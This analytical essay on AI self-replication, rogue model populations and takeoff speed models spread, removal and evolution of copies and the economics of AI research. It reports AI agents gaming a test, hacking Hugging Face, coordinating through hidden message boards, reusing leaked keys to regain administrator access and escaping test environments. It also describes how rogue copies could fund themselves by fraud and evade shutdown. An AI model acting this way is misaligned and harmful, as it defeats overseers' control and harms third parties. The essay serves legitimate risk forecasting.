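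OpenAI's account of the incident describes no copying of model weights. This doesn't prove that none occurred, but the attack didn't need any, because OpenAI had started all the agents itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave one another messages. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents were posting. About 1,200 had joined by 13 July, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The plan spread among copies that were already running, which was much faster than making new ones, but it could reach only as many agents as OpenAI had launched.

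The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so stopping them there stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Copies running on machines elsewhere could have continued the attack.

Even so, cleaning up took several attempts. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, but staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found access keys that earlier agents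 had left behind and used them to become administrators again. OpenAI shut down the last known version of the research model's family on 29 July, 32 days after the alert.

Other developers had smaller incidents. Kommersant's *Как ИИ выходил из-под контроля за последний год*, a Russian chronology, reports that agents left the test environment in 10 of AISI's 122 runs of one task. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that reached 15 real computers. Of these incidents, this was the most like the spread of a computer worm, but the package was an ordinary program, not a copy of the model.

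Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees the Hugging Face attack as close to an attempted takeover. According to Christiano and Wiblin's 2026 introduction to his lectures, the main differences are that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. Copying themselves would have been a further step, since it would have given the agents chips that OpenAI couldn't switch off.

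The incidents weaken O'Reilly's objection about easy targets but not the one about moving large files. They also provide little evidence that models seek replication for its own sake, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate by the end of 2025, although the success rate in its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. But a person could instruct an open-weight model to spread, and the model's own motives would then hardly matter.

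### A model of spread and removal

The number of self-made copies depends on how quickly they multiply, how quickly people remove them and how many machines they can use. A simple equation combines the three:

dN/dt = b × N × (1 − N/K) − d × N

N is the number of copies and K the number of usable machines. Each copy makes b new copies a day while free machines are plentiful, and people remove a share d of the copies each day. While N is far below K, the doubling time is

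ln 2 ÷ (b − d)

If each copy makes 0.5 new ones a day and people remove copies at a rate of 0.4 per copy per day, the population doubles about every 7 days. At a removal rate of 0.55, it halves about every 14 days. The table keeps the copying rate, b, at 0.5 and varies only the removal rate.

| Removal rate per day | What happens at first | Share of usable machines eventually occupied |
|---|---|---|
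| 0.07 | Doubles every 1.6 days | 86% |
| 0.40 | Doubles every 7 days | 20% |
| 0.45 | Doubles every 14 days | 10% |
| 0.50 | No growth | None |
| 0.55 | Halves every 14 days | None |

Removal also lowers the ceiling. At a removal rate of 0.4, a population of a million copies would need five million usable machines.

Nobody has measured b or d for a real population of models. The laboratory results suggest that b could be well above 0.5 if targets were plentiful. A copy that made one attempt an hour and succeeded 6% to 19% of the time would produce between 1.4 and 4.6 new copies a day. Outside a laboratory, it would first have to find targets. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it.

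The evidence on removal is no better. The cited median time for companies to detect an intruder is 10 days, which would give the 0.07 in the table if companies removed intruders as soon as they noticed them. Hugging Face locked the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, which corresponds to a removal rate of roughly 0.5. With b at 0.5, the population doubles in under two days at the lower removal rate and doesn't grow at the higher one.

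Small errors matter a lot when the two rates are close. Suppose a forecaster estimates b at 0.5 per day and d at 0.4 per day, and each could be wrong by 20% in either direction. The population could then be doubling about every two and a half days or halving about every nine.

Chance also matters while there are few copies. Even if b exceeds d, people may remove the only copy before it makes another. If removals are independent, a single copy and its descendants eventually die out with probability d/b, which is 80% when d is 0.4 and b is 0.5. With ten starting copies, the chance that they all die out is about 11%. Several escapes could therefore die out even under conditions that favour growth, so the absence of an outbreak so far is only weak evidence that the next escape would fail.

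The equation leaves out people's reactions. As a population of copies grows and becomes easier to notice, defenders would probably learn to recognise it, which raises d, and fix the weaknesses it uses, which lowers both b and K. They could also remove thousands of copies at once if one cloud company hosted them. Assuming a constant removal rate therefore probably overstates long-run growth, unless the copies improve faster than the defences do.

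### Why computer worms are a poor guide

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. David Moore and colleagues found that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in about 14 hours on 19 July 2001. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It stopped growing almost immediately because only about 75,000 machines were vulnerable.

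Both worms were tiny and ran on ordinary computers. The next table compares them with one of the models from the Palisade tests and with a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

| | Size | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | Computers with certain Microsoft database software |
| Code Red | About 4 kilobytes | 32 millionths of a second | Microsoft web servers |
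| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | Two H100s |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | At least 13 H100s |

Transfer time alone wouldn't keep a population small. At a bit over two hours per transfer, one copy could send its weights to ten machines a day, and each of those could do the same. The four-machine chain took about 54 minutes per step. If the population had kept doubling at that pace, it would have passed 100 million copies within a day. That is several times as many as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run, so the population would have run out of machines long before then.

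The shortage of suitable machines is the bigger difference. Slammer could run on a vulnerable computer that was already busy. A large model needs most of the memory of several expensive chips. The people using those chips are usually paying by the hour and would notice if their own jobs slowed down or failed. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, though that fraction is growing.

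Smaller models can run on more machines. A model that fits on a good gaming computer could have a maximum number of copies many times higher than a trillion-parameter model, and each copy would take less time to send. But it would be less able to break into computers, earn money or do research. This trade-off is rather reassuring for takeoff speed, because the models that spread most easily would contribute least to AI progress. The trade-off will change, though, since better methods keep giving small models abilities that only large ones used to have.

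### How large could a rogue population become?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024, found no decisive barrier to a large population of agents running outside anyone's control. Agents could earn money, perhaps through online fraud, and use it to rent or buy chips, so they wouldn't have to rely on breaking into computers as a worm does. They could then spread across many hidden sites, making it hard for the authorities to shut them all down.

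If a model could earn money, it could spread to any machine available for rent, instead of being limited to machines with weak security. Renting two H100s costs about $120 to $190 a day. Suppose a copy of Qwen3.5-122B running on two H100s earned twice its rent and got paid every week. Each copy's weekly income would pay for two copies the following week, so the number of copies would double every week without the model having to break into any machines.

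A copy seems unlikely to earn twice its rent honestly. Anyone can legally rent the same chips and run the same open-weight model, and competition should push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it. Copies that turned to fraud might earn more, but victims, banks and the police would have reasons to track them down. A larger model might find better-paid work, but renting 13 H100s costs roughly $800 to $1,250 a day. Rogue copies would also have to bid against frontier developers for the same scarce chips.

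Weak security and slow responses favour METR's view. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company took weeks to deal with the agents even though it controlled the computers they ran on. No single organisation could deal with copies spread across many countries. Models have also improved since METR published its analysis, which predates every model in the Palisade tests.

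Populations of stolen or open-weight models would probably stay small compared with developers' fleets, mainly because chips would be hard to get. Running 10,000 copies of a model that needs two H100s would use 20,000 H100e, about 1% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and 0.1% of what chip makers had sold worldwide.

This argument doesn't cover copies inside a developer's own data centres. The best weights and the most suitable chips are already together there, so a model wouldn't have to send anything across the internet or pay for anything. On 19 July OpenAI's agents became administrators of one of the company's research clusters. This doesn't mean they could reach a frontier model's weights or enough chips to run it, and OpenAI has since restricted access to weights further. But a population of copies that started inside a developer's data centre could grow much faster than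 one that had to find its machines one at a time.

### Uncounted copies in a forecast

Estimates of the world's total compute would already include the chips that self-made copies ran on, just as they include smuggled chips. A forecaster who assigned those chips to their owners would overestimate how much work the owners were getting done and miss the work of the copies. If the copies used 20,000 H100e, the error would be trivial next to the uncertainty about OpenAI's compute alone, which spans nearly a million H100e. If the copies ran inside a developer's fleet, the error could be much larger, and the extra copies would look like ordinary inference.

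Uncounted copies would affect a takeoff forecast most if they did AI research. But they would have little compute for experiments, so they would probably speed up AI progress much less than the same number of copies in a laboratory. They could still matter if developers agreed to slow down, because copies outside the developers' control wouldn't be covered by the agreement.

Estimates of the population's growth could also be wrong, because outsiders would count only the detected copies. From that count alone, they couldn't tell a change in the population from a change in detection. Suppose the true population doubles every week, so that it grows 16-fold in four weeks. If the share detected doubles over that time, the count grows 32-fold and the doubling time seems to be 5.6 days. If the share falls to a quarter of what it was, the count grows only 4-fold and the doubling time seems to be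 two weeks.

Developers now have less reason to test whether models can copy themselves. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate on their own, but Anthropic weakened that rule in 2024 and dropped it in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI has moved self-replication to a category that does not affect whether it releases a model.

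## Would copies change as they spread?

In the simple equation for spread and removal, every copy has the same copying rate and risk of removal. If copies changed as they spread and passed their changes on, those that copied fastest or hid best would make up a growing share of the population. This process, natural selection, could make a population grow faster and faster without anybody improving the model, and forecasts based on chips and research would not account for it. But selection needs differences that later copies inherit, and copying a file doesn't normally create any.

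### What can change in a copy

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* cites a figure of at most about one error per 10 billion base pairs when living cells copy DNA. At the same error rate per bit, a copy of Qwen3.5-122B's 119-gigabyte file would contain about 95 wrong bits. But copying software can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, at both ends and send the data again if the two don't match, so a copy usually has no errors.

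Variation has to come from somewhere else. An agent consists of its weights plus written instructions, notes or other memory, tools, and the ordinary code that connects them.

| Change | Alters the weights? | Do later copies inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | Yes, if the agent copies the new weights and not the original file |
| Compression to fit smaller chips | Yes | Yes, including the lost precision |
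| Altered instructions | No | Only if the agent passes on the altered text |
| Accumulated memory | No | Only if the agent sends its notes along |
| New tools | No | Only if the new machine gets them too |
| Rewritten agent code | Not unless the new code retrains the model | Yes, if the agent copies its current code |

Training all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running the model, though some methods need less because they train only a small add-on to the weights. A copy running on two rented H100s could much more easily edit its instructions, notes or code, so most early variation would probably be outside the weights.

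Identical copies also behave differently by chance, because models usually choose their tokens partly at random. A copy that happened to find an easy target would leave more descendants, but they would be no better at finding targets than other copies, so selection could not act on this kind of variation.

Agents can also pick up useful information from agents that are not their parents, which biologists call horizontal transmission. In July, OpenAI's agents used access keys that earlier agents, running on a different model, had left behind. Natural selection weakens when innovations pass freely between lineages, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but that doesn't make takeoff much easier to forecast. A trick posted on a shared message board can reach every agent within hours, whereas under selection it would spread only as fast as its discoverer's descendants multiplied.

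### How fast selection could act

The biologist Ronald Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. In its simplest form, it equates the rate at which selection raises a population's average fitness with the variance in fitness:

d(average fitness)/dt = variance in fitness

Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies, and only inherited differences count. Suppose half the copies in a population multiply at a rate of 0.4 per day and the other half at 0.6. The average growth rate is 0.5 and the variance is 0.1², or 0.01, so the average initially rises by 0.01 a day.

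| Day | Share of the faster type | Average growth rate per day | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.576 | 0.0042 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.0001 |

The population's doubling time falls from 1.4 days to a bit under 1.2 and then stays there, because selection can raise the average only as far as the best type already present. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) explains that selection ends once the fittest type has taken over and the variance has fallen to zero. A population of exact copies has no variance to begin with, so the theorem predicts no gain.

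Average fitness doesn't always rise, even when copies differ. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows that the equation setting its rate of increase equal to the variance in fitness holds only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness is constant. If copies were running out of usable machines, every type's growth rate would fall, and the average could drop while the faster type was still gaining share. Baez proves that the variance still determines how fast the mix of types changes. A forecaster could therefore see a population evolve rapidly while its growth slowed.

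Selection also takes many generations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) simulates six types of AI over 200 AI generations and warns that a population's behaviour shortly after humans lose control may differ considerably from what selection eventually produces. At 54 minutes per generation, the pace of the one successful chain across four countries, 200 generations would take about a week. At one generation every two days, they would take more than a year, and by then a model that was at the frontier at the start would be out of date.

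### How much change is too much

Selection can't improve a population beyond its best existing type without new variation, but most random changes to a working system make it worse. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses an equation from the geneticist George Price that adds Fisher's gain from selection to the average change in fitness between parents and offspring. In the example above, selection initially raises the average growth rate by 0.01 a day. If faulty changes lowered it by more than that each day, the average growth rate would fall despite selection.

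In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much random change a type can survive. Take a sequence with L sites, each of which has a probability u of an error when the sequence is copied. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, or roughly e^(−uL). Suppose the original multiplies s times as fast as its altered versions. It persists only if its advantage makes up for its spoiled copies, so that s × e^(−uL) is above 1. Rearranging gives Eigen's error threshold:

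L < ln(s) / u

An agent that rewrites its own code as it spreads might need 2,000 lines to work properly. If the intact version spreads twice as fast as damaged ones, s is 2 and ln(s) is about 0.69. If each line has a 1 in 5,000 chance of damage per copy, the limit is about 3,500 lines and the intact version persists. At 1 in 2,000, the limit is about 1,400 lines and only 37% of the intact version's copies are intact. It then produces about 0.74 intact copies for every copy a damaged version makes. Because that is below 1, damaged versions take over even though they spread more slowly.

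The population need not die out when this happens. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) uses a model with two types to show how the fittest type can be lost without extinction. Suppose the fitter type leaves three offspring, half of which are altered, while a sturdier type leaves two and loses a quarter of them. Each leaves 1.5 faithful copies. If errors become slightly more common, the fitter type disappears, but the population still grows by nearly half each generation. A population of AI agents could likewise keep spreading while becoming less capable.

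Eigen's formula is only a rough guide for software because it counts every change as harmful, and many edits to a program make no difference. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* extends the formula to allow for harmless changes. If half of all changes are harmless, the permitted length roughly doubles. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* adds that whether a threshold exists depends on how fitness varies from one sequence to another. Most studies assume one best sequence and no fatal errors. Neither assumption fits code well. For example, a single wrong character can stop a program from running.

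More basically, an AI redesigning itself doesn't change lines of code at random. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs, in which each program proposes its successors and humans decide how much compute to give them. He proves that fitness can fall towards zero in this model, but that it converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only reproduces itself exactly. Evolution would stop if every program were locked, but locked copies preserve progress while other programs keep experimenting.

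### Self-modifying agents

The best-known experiment with agents that rewrite themselves also kept earlier versions of the agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, their program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent used records of its own test results to propose a new feature, then wrote the feature into its own code. The program added the new version to the archive if it still worked and could still edit code, and discarded it otherwise.

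The agents' best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best, but the weights of the underlying model did not change.

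Part of the improvement carried over to other models. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original scored 23% and the evolved one 33%. Inherited code can therefore greatly affect performance even when the weights stay the same, but the size of the effect depends on the model that runs it.

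Two comparison runs stalled. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in its offspring didn't lead to better modifications, and gains tapered off quickly. In the other, the program kept only the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. With the full archive, the line leading to the best agent recovered from two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56. The archive let the program return to any earlier agent, which fits Harris's result about locked copies.

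Other systems relax some of the restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent let the system edit its own procedure for making modifications, whereas Zhang and colleagues had fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. That is close to the measure that matters in Harris's theory. He shows that long-run success depends much more on how good a program's line is at designing successful descendants than on how well the program itself performs.

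These experiments show that agents can produce useful, heritable changes within days. They don't measure how fast copies would change while spreading on their own, because the researchers supplied the tests, discarded the failures and paid for the compute. A copy on a hijacked machine would have no archive unless it kept one, and testing each change on dozens of tasks would take up chips it could otherwise use to spread.

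### Tierra and Avida

Researchers in artificial life have studied self-copying programs since long before language models. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, which he started with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a computer's memory, with random errors. He rewarded only copying. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which lacked copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Eventually a program of 22 instructions evolved that could copy itself without help, almost six times as fast as the original.

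Tierra's programs had no tasks to pass or fail, so they have no failure rate. Artificial life researchers generally agree that its runs stopped producing major novelties after a while. Tierra fell well short of the field's goal of unlimited novelty, as in biology.

Programs in Avida, a later system, also copy themselves with random errors, but they earn extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported on 50 populations that all began with a program that could only copy itself. By the end of the experiment, the hardest rewarded operation had evolved in 23 of them. When the researchers rewarded only that operation and not the simpler ones, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

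Avida's more complex abilities depended on experimenters rewarding the intermediate steps. Tierra had no such rewards, and its fastest copiers became simpler. Unlike the programs in either system, language models can plan their changes, so the stall rate doesn't apply directly to them. But Tierra's result is a reason not to assume that a population under pressure to spread will become more intelligent.

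### Would selection shape AI populations?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will shape AI whether or not anyone intends it to. He expects competing companies and militaries to adopt whichever agents give them an advantage, and he expects the most successful agents to automate human roles, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) bases the same argument on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI models meet all three, since developers build new models on the methods of successful ones and drop the rest.

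Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are only a minimum. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have often selected for obedience. As long as developers decide which models to copy, they can favour docile ones, even in a highly competitive market. Developers also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection usually works through small changes along separate lines of descent.

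This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI, but it assumes that breeders can see what they are selecting. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators makes a program more likely to be copied, selection increases deception along with real ability. He suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which programs are copied. That might help, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of that kind.

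The two sides agree more about copies that nobody controls. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could pose a grave danger. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe how copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently could replace the others. In a 2026 paper on evolvable AI, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" settings.

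Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the ecosystem setting is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he classes automated searches for better prompts and models as domesticated evolution, because people set the benchmarks and control which versions reproduce. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits that description. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against irreversible harm. That is a reason to prepare early, but it isn't evidence of how soon AI might evolve outside human control.

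The main weakness of the selection argument as a guide to takeoff speed is that a model can be good at spreading without being generally capable. Selection would tend to favour small models, which spread most easily but contribute least to AI research, although copies would need some general skills to earn money or break into well-defended computers. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more useful for forecasting how AI systems might behave than how quickly they will improve.

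### Why nobody has measured the rate of change

Nobody has counted the differences between AI models and their copies in the wild, as biologists can with the DNA of parents and offspring. The main reason is that there is no known population of self-copying models to sample. The longest demonstration outside a single laboratory network had three copying steps, far too few to estimate a rate of change.

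It's also unclear what to count as one change. DNA has a natural unit, the base pair, but an agent might change one word of its instructions or replace its whole program, and the single word could have the larger effect. Counting changes would be of little use without also recording how many copies each variant made. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no reproducible way to judge when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

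Published open-weight models vary because people often retrain and compress them, but those people choose the changes and decide what to share. This variation gives little evidence of what a model would change on its own. If self-copying models began to spread, investigators would mostly catch the ones that hid badly, so even a large sample could give the wrong rate of change.

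## How fast does AI research improve AI, and why is the rate uncertain?

Agents that rewrite their own code improve the software around a model, while developers improve the model itself, with AI now doing part of the research. Takeoff speed depends on how fast developers' methods are already improving and on how much a better model raises that pace. Published figures for the current pace range from 9% to 13-fold a year, mostly because researchers have measured different things. The effect of better models on the pace is harder to measure, and researchers usually calculate it from the same figures.

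### Estimates of algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and track how much less compute or money it takes to reach it.

| What fell | Evidence | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a fixed loss | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Training compute for a fixed score at recognising images | Image classifiers | 2.5-fold |
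| Training compute, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | Old designs retrained with and without each innovation | 1.09-fold |
| Training compute for a fixed level of capability | Many benchmarks combined | about 6-fold |
| Inference compute for a fixed score | Prices of open-weight models, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2-fold |
| Cost of a fixed score | Costs of running models | about 13-fold |

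The older figure of roughly threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that in that study's data the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also led by Ho, in which efficiency grows roughly sixfold a year, doubling about every 4.5 months. The newer study combines scores on many benchmarks, so it also counts gains from training after pretraining. A measure based on loss would miss nearly all the progress from GPT-4o to o3.

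Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, from September 2026, measures the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. That cost falls when methods improve, but also when chips get better, when sellers accept lower margins, and when developers spend more on training so that they can run a smaller model. According to Tadepalli, using 10 to 100 times as much training compute lets a developer cut inference compute about tenfold in this last way, without any new idea. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of better hardware from the prices of open-weight models and found that the remaining decline was 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

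The figure of 9% a year comes from another study led by Gundlach, which retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. Together, these innovations made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help much more in large training runs than in small ones, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If developers' compute stopped growing, they might find fewer of the gains that depend on scale.

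Over three years, threefold annual progress would multiply efficiency by 27, sixfold by 216 and 13-fold by about 2,200. For takeoff, the inference estimate bears most directly on how many copies a fixed set of chips can run, and the training estimates on how capable a model those chips can produce. The cost of reaching a fixed score reflects both kinds of efficiency as well as commercial decisions, so it's a poor guide to either kind.

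### The feedback equation

Most economic models of the feedback use a version of the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse applied to technology as a whole:

software growth rate = (research effort)^a × (software level)^(−b)

Here a (their λ) is how much extra effort speeds up progress, and b (their β) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the growth rate halves each time the software level doubles, unless effort rises to compensate. The returns to research, r, equal a/b.

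Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in step with the software level, and the equation becomes

software growth rate ∝ (software level)^(a − b)

Growth accelerates if a is larger than b, that is, if r is above 1. The next table gives the total time for successive doublings when b is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months.

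| Doublings | a = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | a = 1 (r = 1) | a = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 5 | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 10 | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

The three cases would look nearly the same after a year, but the tenth doubling would take less than 2 months if r is 1.2 and almost 21 months if r is 0.8.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between a and b determines how sharply. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, r is still 1.2, but ten doublings take 45 months instead of 35.

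Chan and colleagues' example of nine doublings in about 17 months uses a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three subfields of AI. By the end, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. An a above 1 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. In Tadepalli's model, as in most, a can't exceed 1. Setting a to 1 and lowering b to keep r the same would stretch the 17 months to about 23, which is still a very fast takeoff.

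All of this assumes that AI does all the research. In the simplest model of partial automation, AI does a share s of the research and no task becomes a bottleneck. The exponent is then s × a − b, so growth accelerates only if s × r is above 1. With r at about 1.4, as in Chan and colleagues' example, AI would have to do 72% of the research. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from 1% in March 2026, which would put s × r at about 0.36. This leaves out the much larger amount of work in which Claude assists people, so the true value is probably higher.

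Other models have very different thresholds. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, assuming that tasks only people can do don't create a bottleneck. If they do, adding AI workers helps less and less, although the article argues that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset this.

### Why estimates of r differ

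To estimate r from history, researchers count how many times software efficiency doubled while research effort doubled once. Tadepalli pools four of the efficiency estimates, giving half the weight to the one for inference, and gets about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. He takes research effort at frontier developers to have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings:

r ≈ 1.33 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.07

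The value of r depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. With the same growth in effort, r would be about 0.1 if efficiency improved 9% a year and about 2.1 if it improved sixfold a year.

The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research effort. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Counting compute for experiments as part of the effort would lower r to 0.8. Frontier developers learn from published research as well as from their own staff, so the right growth rate for labour is probably between that of their staff and that of the whole sector.

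The other published estimates that Tadepalli collects have central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4 and argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The estimate for language models measures effort by the number of people who published papers in the field. If people in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong, but it isn't obvious whether it is too high or too low.

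Chan and colleagues list several other possible errors. Compute and research effort grew together in the years these estimates cover, so progress that depended on larger training runs may have been credited to researchers. This would make r too high for a takeoff on a fixed set of chips. Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they count a better model only as more researchers. If one exceptional researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, better models would help more than the estimates allow.

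The equation itself might also fail, because economists have tested it on growth rates of a few percent a year, far below those of a takeoff. And r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond physical limits, but nobody knows how many doublings are left before then.

### Does research need more chips?

A takeoff driven by software alone would multiply the number of AI researchers while the stock of chips hardly changed, so they would have more ideas than they could test. How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits research however many researchers there are.

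Suppose researchers and chips are initially equally important to a laboratory's research, and the laboratory then multiplies its researchers by a million without adding chips. Its effective research effort rises about 250,000-fold if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 2, but doesn't quite double if the elasticity is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond by raising compute per employee more than in proportion, the two inputs are good substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu treated raw compute as the input, they got an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34).

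They got the opposite answer when they assumed that what researchers need is experiments close to the size of a frontier model:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute used to train the frontier model

Here x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller experiments. If a trial run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Frontier models grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. Better algorithms don't relieve the shortage in this version, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments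 and for the frontier training run by the same proportion.

If the elasticity is 2.58, a takeoff driven by software alone is possible whenever r is above 1. If it is near zero, such a takeoff would happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If it is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Compute accounts for about two-thirds of that spending, according to figures Tadepalli cites, so r would have to be above 3. None of the central estimates he lists is that high.

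The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no history of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year, which would leave far more for research. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption especially weakens the −0.10 estimate, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run.

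The 2.58 estimate is based on better data but fails a check. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but doing so changes it completely.

Gundlach's work on old designs gives some evidence that researchers need large experiments. Most of the gains it measured came from changes that help more at larger scale, which a small trial could easily miss. But researchers can sometimes detect such a gain without a full-size run by testing an idea at several small sizes and extending the trend, as they already do with scaling laws. If AI got better at this, x would rise, and a fixed set of chips would support more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant in their analysis.

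Developers could narrow this dispute fairly easily, because they know how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to report this breakdown.

### How long each cycle takes

An improved model has to be finished before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and it varies a lot with the kind of improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours for each round of changes to its agents' code, whereas a frontier training run can take three months or more, and new chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

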